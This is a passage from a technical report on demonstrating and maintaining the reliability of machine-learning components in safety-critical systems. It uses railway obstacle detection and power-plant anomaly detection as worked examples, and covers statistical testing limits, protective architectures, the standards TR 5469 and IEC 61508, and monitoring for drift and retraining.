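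Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system:

probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is only 50%. Yet one requirement the paper cites, for a safety-critical processor on urban trains, is a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour.

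An observer can claim more only if they already have good reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons and found them too weak for such targets. For example, if a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, an observer with no other knowledge should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

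According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidelines were more practical when Littlewood and Strigini wrote. They told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that 29,956 failure-free tests can support. Any further risk reduction has to come from the rest of the plant.

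### Which claims are within reach

Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aircraft target falls to 1.32 years. That figure assumes that testers can check the answers equally fast.

The obstacle detector benefits from this because it is expected to encounter a person only once every two years, so the 299 staged runs represent nearly 600 years of service for one train. The limit on false stops is also testable, since three months of ordinary running without a false stop would support a rate below one a month.

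The power plant's anomaly detector is harder to test, because creating 299 faults would damage the turbine. If the detector finds all 20 past faults in its developers' records, they can claim only that it misses fewer than 14% of such faults.

Learned components also depend more on these tests than conventional software does. If testing cannot show that conventional railway software meets its required failure rate, a specification, a reviewed design and code coverage can still support it. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of evidence inadequate for very low failure rates.

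### Frames, scenes and conditions

The formulas assume independent tests, but video frames are far from independent, because each looks almost the same as the one a tenth of a second earlier. If 100 people each stay in view for 20 seconds, the video contains 200 frames of each person, or 20,000 in total. A detector that misses one person in all 200 frames has the same per-frame accuracy, 99%, as one that misses each person in two frames and detects them in the other 198.

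Counting frames also exaggerates the evidence. If a detector gets all 20,000 frames right, the formula seems to support an error rate below about 1 in 6,700, but the 100 encounters support only a miss rate below about 3%. The 299 test images for each case in the earlier data plan therefore have to come from 299 separate scenes.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each classifier decision, rather than each camera reading, as one test. They accept that consecutive decisions may still be linked, so the tests are only approximately independent. For the train, a whole encounter is a safer unit, but 299 runs with the same dummy on one sunny afternoon would still be far too similar to count as independent tests.

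Test conditions also have to match those in service. Suppose one encounter in ten happens at night, and the detector misses 20% of people at night and none by day. Its true miss rate is 2%, twice the limit, but no amount of daytime testing will reveal a miss. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. A railway can weight its results by how often each condition occurs, as described earlier, but only if it has tested the detector in each one.

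### Conservative Bayesian inference

One reply to the classic argument is to combine the test results with what the assessor already knows. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates these probabilities using the results. If the tests produce few or no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

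In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Earlier versions covered failure-free records, and Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures.

Suppose the railway's assessor is 90% sure, before the test runs, that the detector misses no more than one person in 1,000. The required limit is still one in 100. For a clean record, the least favourable prior gives a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is barely above one in 100, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After n clean runs:

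confidence = (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 runs. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, it takes 326 runs, more than the classical calculation's 299. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, so these figures compare only the amount of testing required. The reduction from 299 to 83 comes entirely from evidence gathered before the test, which is scarce for a learned component. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simpler, conventional safety subsystem could provide some of it.

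A prior that is conservative for one reliability claim may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated the lowest probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failure. The least favourable prior for that question differs from the one for a limit on the failure rate, so an assessor has to repeat the analysis for each claim.

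Their 2026 paper examines what happens after a failure, using a hypothetical safety monitor in an automated car. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. At the start, the assessor is 90% sure that it fails in no more than about one decision in 9 billion. The monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion decisions without a failure, and the assessor wants to get back to 95% confidence.

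If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred, and has evidence that even good monitors sometimes fail in both ways, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to restore confidence. That is about 1,000 times as many as when the assessor knows only that it failed. Without such evidence, confidence drops to zero and no amount of testing restores it, because an acceptable monitor might never make this kind of error, in which case a single one shows that the monitor is unacceptable.

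These targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from accident rates. The practical lesson for a railway is to record whether each failure was a missed person or a false stop, because a count that combines the two can make the detector look much safer than the evidence supports.

Doubt about whether tests are independent can be just as damaging. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing is futile if the assessor begins with too little confidence, because failure-free results will eventually lower it. In an example from the 2026 paper, confidence first rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero unless the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. A very long run without failures may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. If the detector fails mostly in fog,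 a summer without failures is poor evidence of how it will perform in a foggy November.

### Simulated rarities and large fleets

Importance sampling simulates rare scenes more often than they occur in operation, then weights the results to correct for the difference. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying on the track in fog, and the detector misses 5% of these people but no one else. Ordinary sampling would produce about one miss in 20,000 encounters. If half the simulated encounters show this scene, about one in 40 produces a miss. Each miss is then given a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is still 1 in 20,000.

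The method saves a great deal of testing, but any error in the assumed frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated miss rate. If people lie in fog in one encounter out of 100, ten times as often as assumed, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate. The railway also has to know which scenes to make more common in the tests, and the detector has to respond to simulated fog as it would to real fog. Salako and Muhammad say that such methods typically require a validated simulation model.

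A fleet provides real conditions and many more hours. If 1,000 trains each run 18 hours a day, they accumulate 300 million hours in about 46 years. That is still too long for a SIL 4 claim, but a fleet could support more modest limits within months. The trains need the same version of the model and similar equipment, and someone has to find the failures. Staff can check the video after an unnecessary stop, but they may never learn that the detector missed a person who then stepped off the track.

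### Whether past service counts after an update

The fleet's record is evidence only about the version of the model it was running. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the software could become. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining can alter millions of parameters at once, and Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining of a component as a change that may alter the failure rate.

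If the railway discards its old record after every update, it can never have more than a year of evidence for a model retrained each year, but if it keeps the whole record, it may count successes that the new model would not repeat. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises both extremes and uses conservative Bayesian inference to give old evidence partial credit.

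In their example, an automated car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80% sure that it fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the probability of failure in a summer scenario is below one in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4%, and adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect as those 1,000 winter ones, and further winter driving raises confidence by less and less.

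The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. A railway could try the same calculation after retraining its detector, but it would first need reason to be 90% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one. Weather records can support such a belief about summer and winter, but the evidence for a retrained model would have to come largely from new tests.

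## Containing a wrong output in the wider system

A railway can run enough tests on a closed track to show that its obstacle detector misses at most one person in 100, or perhaps one in 1,000. But a hazard analysis may require a much lower miss rate, and retraining the detector casts doubt on the evidence already collected. Most guidelines therefore assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and rely on protective functions, which are separate parts of the system that keep it safe when this happens.

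Toshiba assumes that a model is imperfect on its own, and 島田 described compensating with checks on inputs and outputs, conventional control and human operation. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency takes a similar approach for industrial plants. Its *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists a mechanism that monitors and corrects the AI's output, an independent safety system, and human involvement. The most detailed international account is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes an architecture that can tolerate a failure as preferable to one that relies only on a better model.

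### Limits on the output

A conventional program can check a model's output if engineers can state in numbers which outputs are safe. Suppose a learned model chooses a train's speed to save energy. Whatever it proposes, the train must be able to stop before a red signal. The distance this takes depends on the speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the braking rate a:

stopping distance = vt + v² ÷ 2a

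At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres to stop. The program compares this with the distance to the signal and applies the brakes when the margin runs out. It doesn't have to check whether the model's choice saves energy, and engineers can assure its few lines of code by the conventional method.

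A fixed speed limit would work badly here, because 72 km/h is safe 500 metres from the signal but dangerous at 200 metres. For any system that takes time to respond, TR 5469 recommends limits that depend on the system's current state, and a check that acts while the system can still reach a safe state. Control engineers can calculate such limits with barrier functions, which define a region that a controller can keep the system inside.

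Limits on a model's output let dangerous outputs through if they are too loose, but if they are too tight, the output may just follow them and the model adds nothing. An output within the limits can still be wrong. A wind farm can generate anything from zero to its full capacity, so a range check would accept a forecast of 90 MW on a day when a 100 MW farm produces 10 MW.

Engineers who can't check each output can sometimes monitor the total number. In the power line example that 島田 discussed, the system sends an alert when the model marks far more spots than usual. This could catch errors caused by a change of season, but it wouldn't catch an individual missed crack.

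### A simple controller that takes over

A monitor can switch control to a simpler back-up instead of correcting an output. The energy-saving train might have a conventional speed controller that uses more electricity but that engineers can fully verify. In other systems, the back-up may only turn the equipment off.

Switching to a back-up works only if the monitor detects the problem early enough and the back-up can operate safely from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. The back-up also must not depend on whatever caused the model's error. If a faulty speed sensor causes the learned controller to drive too fast, a conventional controller using the same sensor will also drive too fast.

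A train can usually stop, but a power grid has no equivalent because disconnecting customers is itself a harm. If a grid operator stops trusting a learned model that schedules power stations, the operator needs another way to schedule them, such as a conventional optimisation program or staff working from an earlier plan. That back-up is much harder to build and verify than a train's emergency brake.

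Unnecessary switching is also a problem. If each of 50 trains switches to its back-up unnecessarily once a month, the operator has about five such events every three days. The operator may then make the monitor less sensitive, so it will also react later to real trouble.

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, adapted this architecture to shutdown systems in process plants. Their version combines limits on the output, a supervisor and a back-up that does little more than reach a safe state. Even with these protections, they expected AI to be used inside a shutdown function only in rare cases.

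The monitor can itself be a learned model, such as a smaller network that predicts when the main model's output can be trusted. TR 5469 allows this, but developers then have to justify how independent the monitor is of the main model. Justifying independence is also the main difficulty with duplicate models.

### Duplicate models and shared errors

島田 presented a scheme for image recognition in an automated car. It combines two opaque models, a rule-based model whose decisions people can follow, and a system that monitors for abnormal outputs and protects against them. A driver can also take manual control. The two opaque models are meant to compensate for each other's errors, and the rule-based model reaches its answer in a different way.

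Suppose a railway installs two such models, each of which misses 1% of people on the track, and the train brakes if either detects someone. It then misses only the people that both models miss. If the models' errors are independent:

joint miss rate = 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

But if a fifth of the people missed by one model are also missed by the other:

joint miss rate = 1% × 20% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

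The second model still helps, but the result is 20 times worse than the calculation for independent errors suggests. The benefit also depends on how the railway combines the answers. Suppose each model alone would cause one unnecessary stop a month, and a fifth of these are shared too:

| Arrangement | People missed | Unnecessary stops per month |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1 |
| Two models, either can stop the train | 0.2% | 1.8 |
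| Two models, both must detect an obstacle | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The arrangement that misses the fewest people nearly doubles the number of unnecessary stops. The railway could reduce both kinds of error by using a majority vote among three models, but the vote can't correct an error that at least two of them share.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But the students had trouble with the same difficult cases, and two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have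 produced. On a couple of inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Neural networks also tend to share errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images different networks and people got wrong in object recognition experiments. Convolutional networks made very similar errors even when their structures differed. The overlap between the errors of networks and people was little more than chance, so an attentive person may be a much more independent check than a second network.

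TR 5469 suggests several ways to make duplicate models less alike, such as using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. For the train, a thermal camera would probably help more than a second model using the same video, since a person in dark clothes at night is hard to see in any ordinary image. Two models trained on separate sets of photographs will still share a blind spot if neither set includes people lying down.

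A developer who relies on redundancy must also address common causes of failure. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that there are none, but a simulator can reveal only the causes its designers have included. Tests on a real track are realistic but few. In 299 runs, each model would miss about three dummies, far too few to tell whether a fifth of their misses are shared. The railway should therefore test the pair as one system. To support a joint miss rate below 1 in 500, it needs 1,497 runs in which at least one model detects the dummy. For 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956 runs, the same number as for a single model.

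### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags images unlike the training data, so that the train can slow down or hand over to a driver before the model makes a mistake. Simple checks measure whether an image is too dark or blurred. Others compare the model's internal activity with its activity on training images, or check whether several models give different outputs.

Checking each measurement against a range is rarely enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, every pixel in an image of a flooded track may have an ordinary brightness even though the combination is new. According to TR 5469, simple boundaries are therefore unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when inputs have many dimensions. The model's confidence score is also a poor guide by itself, because a classifier's score can be very high when its output is wrong.

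More elaborate methods can fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of things such as frogs, horses and lorries to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. A detector based on that rating would have accepted the house numbers as familiar.

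Even a good detector may raise too many false warnings. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. About 65 of the train's 648,000 images a day are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 62 of them. It also flags about 6,480 familiar images, so fewer than one warning in 100 is genuine. The railway could require several flagged images in a row, but this helps less than it seems, because a false warning on one image will often recur on the next.

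A model can also produce a correct output from an unfamiliar input. A new advertisement beside the track may be unlike anything in the training data without affecting the model's output. Conversely, the model may miss a person in a scene that resembles thousands of training images. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not prevent that error, so such detectors can only supplement checks on the output.

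### Human confirmation

People can bring knowledge that a model lacks. At the Mikawa power station, an engineer who gets an alert may know that a colleague has just replaced the sensor. To be an effective safeguard, the engineer needs enough time and information to judge the alert, and the authority to act on that judgement.

Time is the main difficulty on a train. At 90 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to check a warning before braking travels another 50 metres. The driver could brake first and check afterwards, but then every false warning would disrupt the journey.

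Confirmation doesn't help with faults the anomaly detector misses, because these produce no alert. To catch them, staff have to keep watching the plant themselves, and people do this poorly when a machine is usually right.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a flight simulation in which participants did other tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when its reliability varied between high and low. These were laboratory tasks, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a train or a control room, but they illustrate how much the overall miss rate can depend on the human supervisor. If a detector misses 1% of people and the driver notices 80% of those misses, the detector and driver together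 miss 0.2%. If the driver notices only a third, they miss 0.67%.

A railway should therefore measure how well the driver and detector perform together, including during some staged detector failures that the driver doesn't expect. Myklebust and colleagues describe Flehmig's proposal that the supervisor be a human so that people trust the system. A human supervisor may help with acceptance, but is a weak safety argument if nobody has measured how often the supervisor notices an error.

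### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 also offers a way to decide how much assurance a use of AI needs. Its usage level describes how the AI affects safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can lead to automatic decisions | Obstacle detector that applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automatic decisions | Model that diagnoses faults in the brake controller |
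| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | Tool that helps develop an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | Tool that helps develop a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Anomaly detector in a power plant |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Passenger-count model on a separate computer |

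The anomaly detector shows why level C is useful. The detector can't block the plant's conventional shutdown system, but if it misses developing faults, the shutdown system may have to act more often. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of an indirect effect.

The technology class describes whether developers know how to assure the AI. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, developers cannot identify such methods. One component can contain technology of several classes. For example, the programming library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

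TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for class III AI at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts apply to every class because the AI is separated from the safety function. A company can therefore make some models acceptable by changing the system around them. Models at levels A1 to C must also stop learning before they enter service, while level D models may continue.

The choice between class II and class III depends largely on judgement. A supplier may argue that its data records, tests and monitors are sufficient for class II, and an assessor may disagree, but TR 5469 gives no measured failure rates that could settle the disagreement. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements.

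The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Companies are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part provides guidance and the third gives examples. Work on the first two parts began in May 2024. The series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still incomplete in April 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of the third part ended.

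### What IEC 61508-3 says about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 mentions AI in its table of techniques for software architecture. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker, summarises the ratings as follows:

| SIL | Rating of AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recommendation for or against |
| 2 to 4 | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique with a justification that the assessor accepts. The entry is also narrower than the blog post suggests. TR 5469 calls it "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". That describes AI that helps a system deal with faults, so it hardly fits an obstacle detector. Another part of the standard suggests that AI could efficiently support supervision in a system with diverse channels. But a developer gains little from arguing that the entry doesn't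 apply, since a trained model still lacks the specification and reviewable design that the rest of the standard assumes.

One of the main changes in the IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition's software part is to limit the requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. The headings in a new annex, "Data Driven Systems", concern configurable parameters rather than trained models. Voting on the final text closes on 13 November 2026.

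The draft of part 1, which covers general requirements, ties class II software to TS 22440 but provides no comparable route for class III. A note published by BSI explains that the draft lets manufacturers apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully sell an obstacle detector as running on a "SIL 3 computer" even if nobody has shown that its model meets any SIL. Buyers should ask which part of the product the level covers.

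### Where no simple check exists

Protective functions work best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A few lines of code can check a train's speed, and a power-flow solver can check a proposed switching action. But no range check or rule can detect when the obstacle detector wrongly reports a clear track, because "clear" is nearly always the right answer. To catch that error, a monitor would need its own perception system to look for a person on the track, and that system would also make errors.

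A different sensor can narrow this gap. Suppose a lidar can reliably detect any solid object within 100 metres, so that conventional software can stop the train without identifying the object. With the braking figures used earlier, a train travelling at about 44 km/h can stop within 100 metres. A train travelling at 90 km/h needs about 360 metres, so if the camera model misses a person and the lidar detects them at 100 metres, the train will still be travelling at about 82 km/h when it reaches them.

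Above 44 km/h, the safety of someone on the track therefore depends mainly on the camera model, however many conventional functions surround it. A second camera model may help, but only to the extent that tests of the two models together can show. AIST does not want any learned component to be assigned AISL 3 or 4, so if the required level is then one of these, the railway has to reduce the risk in another way, such as by fencing the line, keeping a driver or running more slowly.

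## Keeping quality over years of operation

A railway chooses a combination of a camera model, a lidar and a speed limit using a miss rate it measured before the detector entered service. The equipment may then run for 20 years. In a conventional system, technicians regularly recalibrate a pressure sensor but do not change the shutdown program. A program that trips the unit at 110 bar today will still do so in 20 years, and 110 bar will still be too high for the same vessel.

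An unchanged AI model is as consistent as unchanged conventional software, but its accuracy can fall as its surroundings change. Suppose technicians at a power plant replace a bearing's temperature sensor, and the new one reads 0.5 °C higher. A conventional program that shuts the unit down at a fixed limit far above normal is practically unaffected. An AI anomaly detector that reacts to much smaller changes may start raising alerts about a healthy bearing.

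Conventional software can also become unsuitable, for example if the owner installs a weaker vessel, but an engineer planning that change can check the specification to see which functions it affects. No document lists everything a trained model depends on, so a contractor who repaints a station has no way of knowing that the obstacle detector may need a new test.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, after developers collected the training data. In statistical notation, with x for the input and y for the correct output:

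P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Input drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. The first snow of winter and a new camera both cause it, but the correct label for a person in the picture stays the same. Concept drift, in its narrow sense, is a change in P(y | x), the correct output for a given input. *Quality Assurance in MLOps Setting* (Chatterjee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from electricity supply, where companies use smart-meter data to forecast demand. When customers install solar panels or buy electric cars, their usual pattern of demand changes, so the same day of the week with the same weather now requires a different forecast. AIST uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the data distribution over time, so a contract should define the term.

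The timing of drift also matters. 島田 showed how a motor's brushes wear down steadily and then return to full thickness when someone replaces them. A model trained on data from one part of this cycle can lose accuracy in another. Seasons repeat, so a model's accuracy may recover in spring without a fix. Other changes are sudden. In spring 2020, lockdowns closed offices and factories within days, and grid operators had trained their forecasting models on data from earlier years, which included no similar weekdays.

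### How much accuracy models lose

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this kind of ageing on 32 sets of historical data. The data covered weather in Basel, delays at American airports, waiting times at hospital clinics and share prices. The team paired each dataset with four common types of model and simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it some time later. They measured ageing as a ratio:

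relative error = mean squared error at a later date ÷ mean squared error when the model was new

Of the 128 pairs, 91% got worse with age. That figure doesn't show how large the declines were, and the patterns varied widely. On the weather data, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. Some models kept a reasonable median error while their worst errors grew. An operator who tracks only the average would miss this. Errors in predicting flight delays rose and fell over the year, even though the delays themselves had no obvious seasonal pattern.

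Vela and colleagues had chosen data without abrupt changes, and concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. This goes a little too far. If the inputs and their relation to the outcomes had stayed as they were in the training year, a fixed model should not have got worse, so something must have changed, even if it wasn't visible in a chart of the data. They are right, though, that an operator can't rely on visible drift alone to decide when to check a model, because such drift sometimes did no harm and some models failed without it.

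A decline can also be severe. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, tested models built to resemble two companies' tools for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. In the worst case, the AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

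None of these models analysed camera images from a train or sensor readings from a turbine, so the percentages don't transfer to those uses, but the method does. A plant with six years of archived readings can train a detector on the first year and count its false alerts in every later month. The plant can then see, before buying a detector, how quickly that type of model degrades there and whether a simpler one would last longer.

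### What AIST requires in service

The third edition's requirements for maintaining quality in operation (E-1) depend on how the model gets its updates. In shortened form, they are:

| Level | Every system | Model updated offline | Model that learns while in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan for a severe loss of quality caused by outside changes | The same quality management as for the original training | A study of what unexpected deterioration could do, and limits on operation if necessary |
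| 2 adds | Monitoring for deterioration and wrong outputs, as far as the use permits | Tests on the original test data before each update | Regular monitoring, with immediate action if the model falls short |
| 3 adds | A monitoring arrangement, including the staff to run it, that respects privacy | Tests on data from operation, the original test data and regularly refreshed test data | An automatic check that stops a bad update, and a way to correct the model offline |

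AISL 1 requires level 3, so both the obstacle detector and the anomaly detector have to meet all three rows.

In an offline update, developers retrain the model away from the running system and test it before anyone installs it. AIST expects self-driving cars to use offline updates. In a live update, which AIST considers riskier, the model learns from incoming data and changes itself without a person testing the result. TR 5469 rules out live learning for any model that can affect a safety function, even indirectly.

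An anomaly detector that updates itself can learn a slowly developing fault as normal. Suppose a failing bearing warms by 0.1 °C a week, and the detector compares each weekly reading with the average of the previous four. The reading is never more than 0.25 °C above that average, so the detector raises no alarm while the bearing warms by more than 5 °C in a year. Offline retraining can cause the same problem if nobody checks whether the plant was healthy when the new data were collected.

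Item E-0 in the fourth edition of AIST's guideline, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 4 版* (2023), covers monitoring and records. Under this item, operators record the system's inputs, outputs and internal state, any modifications, and changes outside the system. The outside changes include some that a maintenance department might not think to report, such as new operating hours or a new use for the output. If the suburban line starts running trains all night, the detector has to work in the dark far more often, even though the train is unchanged. When staff decide that a change is too small to need a modification, they still record what it affects and how they reached that decision.

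### Why missed obstacles cannot serve as the alarm

The most direct way to monitor the obstacle detector would be to count the people it misses. If each train meets a person on the track once every two years, a fleet of 100 trains has 50 such encounters a year. Suppose the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The railway accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change. By the usual normal approximation, the number of encounters it needs is:

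n = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01))² ≈ 793

At 50 encounters a year, this takes about 16 years, or slightly longer by an exact calculation. The trains would miss about 16 people in that time.

A much larger decline would show up sooner. If the miss rate rose to 10% and the railway investigated whenever it counted three misses in a year, it would have an 89% chance of reacting within the first year. But the detector would miss an average of five people a year, and the 89% figure assumes that staff learn of every miss.

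Staged tests provide evidence faster. If the railway ran about 66 trials a month with dummies, in conditions like those in service, it would have its 793 encounters within a year. Whenever the lidar finds a solid object on the track within 100 metres, conventional software can also check whether the camera model had already reported it. The check also covers maintenance vehicles and fallen branches, which are probably more common than people, though good results on branches don't prove that the model still recognises people.

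### Indirect signs of trouble

AIST describes monitoring accuracy, business results, and the model's outputs and inputs. How easily an operator can monitor accuracy depends on how the correct answers become available. For a demand forecast, they arrive automatically the next day. For the obstacle detector, somebody has to label images. For the anomaly detector, an inspection after an alert shows whether the alert was correct, but nobody dismantles a turbine to look for faults the detector may have missed.

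When correct answers are available, software can raise an alarm if the model's error rate rises by more than its normal variation. Factories have long monitored production lines this way. Without correct answers, software can look for new clusters in the data, watch for a change in the model's confidence scores, or compare recent inputs with the training data.

One such comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose 90% of a bearing's temperature readings in the training data were below 60 °C, and only 65% were last month. The gap is 25 percentage points, and the test uses the largest such gap at any temperature. For two samples of n independent readings each, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about:

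1.36 × √(2 ÷ n)

The threshold is 6.1 percentage points with 1,000 readings in each sample, but only 0.19 with a million. An operator who records every sensor in a plant each second will therefore find "significant" drift almost every week, most of it harmless. The operator has to decide how large a gap matters, preferably by checking which gaps in past data came before a loss of accuracy.

These comparisons also miss drift that changes only the correct answers. If a railway decides that loose tarpaulins now count as obstacles because they catch on the overhead wires, the images stay the same, but the detector is now wrong about every loose tarpaulin. The people who maintain the model will learn of this only if the people who change the rule tell them.

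島田 recommended that someone who knows the site well do the monitoring, since that person can work out why accuracy has fallen. When a reading changes, a maintenance worker may remember that the brushes were recently replaced, which a supplier's engineer in another city may not know.

### When to retrain

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, standard practice is to retrain either at regular intervals or whenever monitoring reveals drift. Regular retraining is easy to budget for, but it can come too late after a sudden change and be unnecessary when little has changed. Retraining in response to drift avoids both problems if the monitoring is reliable, but the results on ageing cast doubt on that. An operator can combine the two by holding an annual review and retraining earlier if an alarm proves justified.

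AIST wants operators to decide, before the system enters service, who will label data from the trains, how the data will get back to the developers, when to discard old data, and what results an update must achieve. Operators also need a plan for the period between the alarm and the update. If the obstacle detector does badly after a new type of train appears on the next track, retraining may take weeks, and until then the railway has to use drivers or run trains more slowly.

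Retraining can also make a neural network worse. A network that trains only on new data may lose what it learned from the old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a detector retrained only on summer images could get worse at recognising people in snow, and operators might not notice until winter. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old images with the new ones, or by using training methods that keep the parameters close to their previous values.

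New data may also be scarce. Chatterjee and colleagues point to a steelmaking process that runs only once or twice a day, which gives a few hundred examples a year to divide between training and testing. A power plant has the same problem after a major overhaul, when its old readings no longer represent normal operation and it has hardly any new ones. The owner should then go back to manual rounds until there is enough data for a new model.

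### Newly introduced errors

Suppose a retrained detector makes errors on 0.8% of inputs and the old version made errors on 1.0%. That looks like a plain improvement. But if only 0.5% of inputs defeat both versions, the new one must be making some errors that the old one did not:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| Old version wrong | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
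| Total | 99.2% | 0.8% | 100% |

In a million inputs, the update corrects 5,000 errors and introduces 3,000. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to 8,000 new errors per million, so developers have to run both versions on the same inputs to count the new errors.

An update can reduce the total number of errors and still make a system more dangerous, for example if the 5,000 corrections concern plastic bags and some of the 3,000 new errors involve people at a level crossing. Staff also adapt to a system's weaknesses. If drivers know that the detector is unreliable at one curve, they watch that curve, and they won't know to watch a different place after the update.

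AIST acknowledges that people in industry find it hard to accept when a product fails on a case it used to handle correctly. It considers some of these failures unavoidable, because further training changes the outputs for old inputs. It therefore asks operators to decide beforehand how they will handle them. A railway might refuse any update that introduces an error in a staged scene with a person on the track, but allow a limited number of new false detections on empty track if the total falls.

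### Releasing an update in stages

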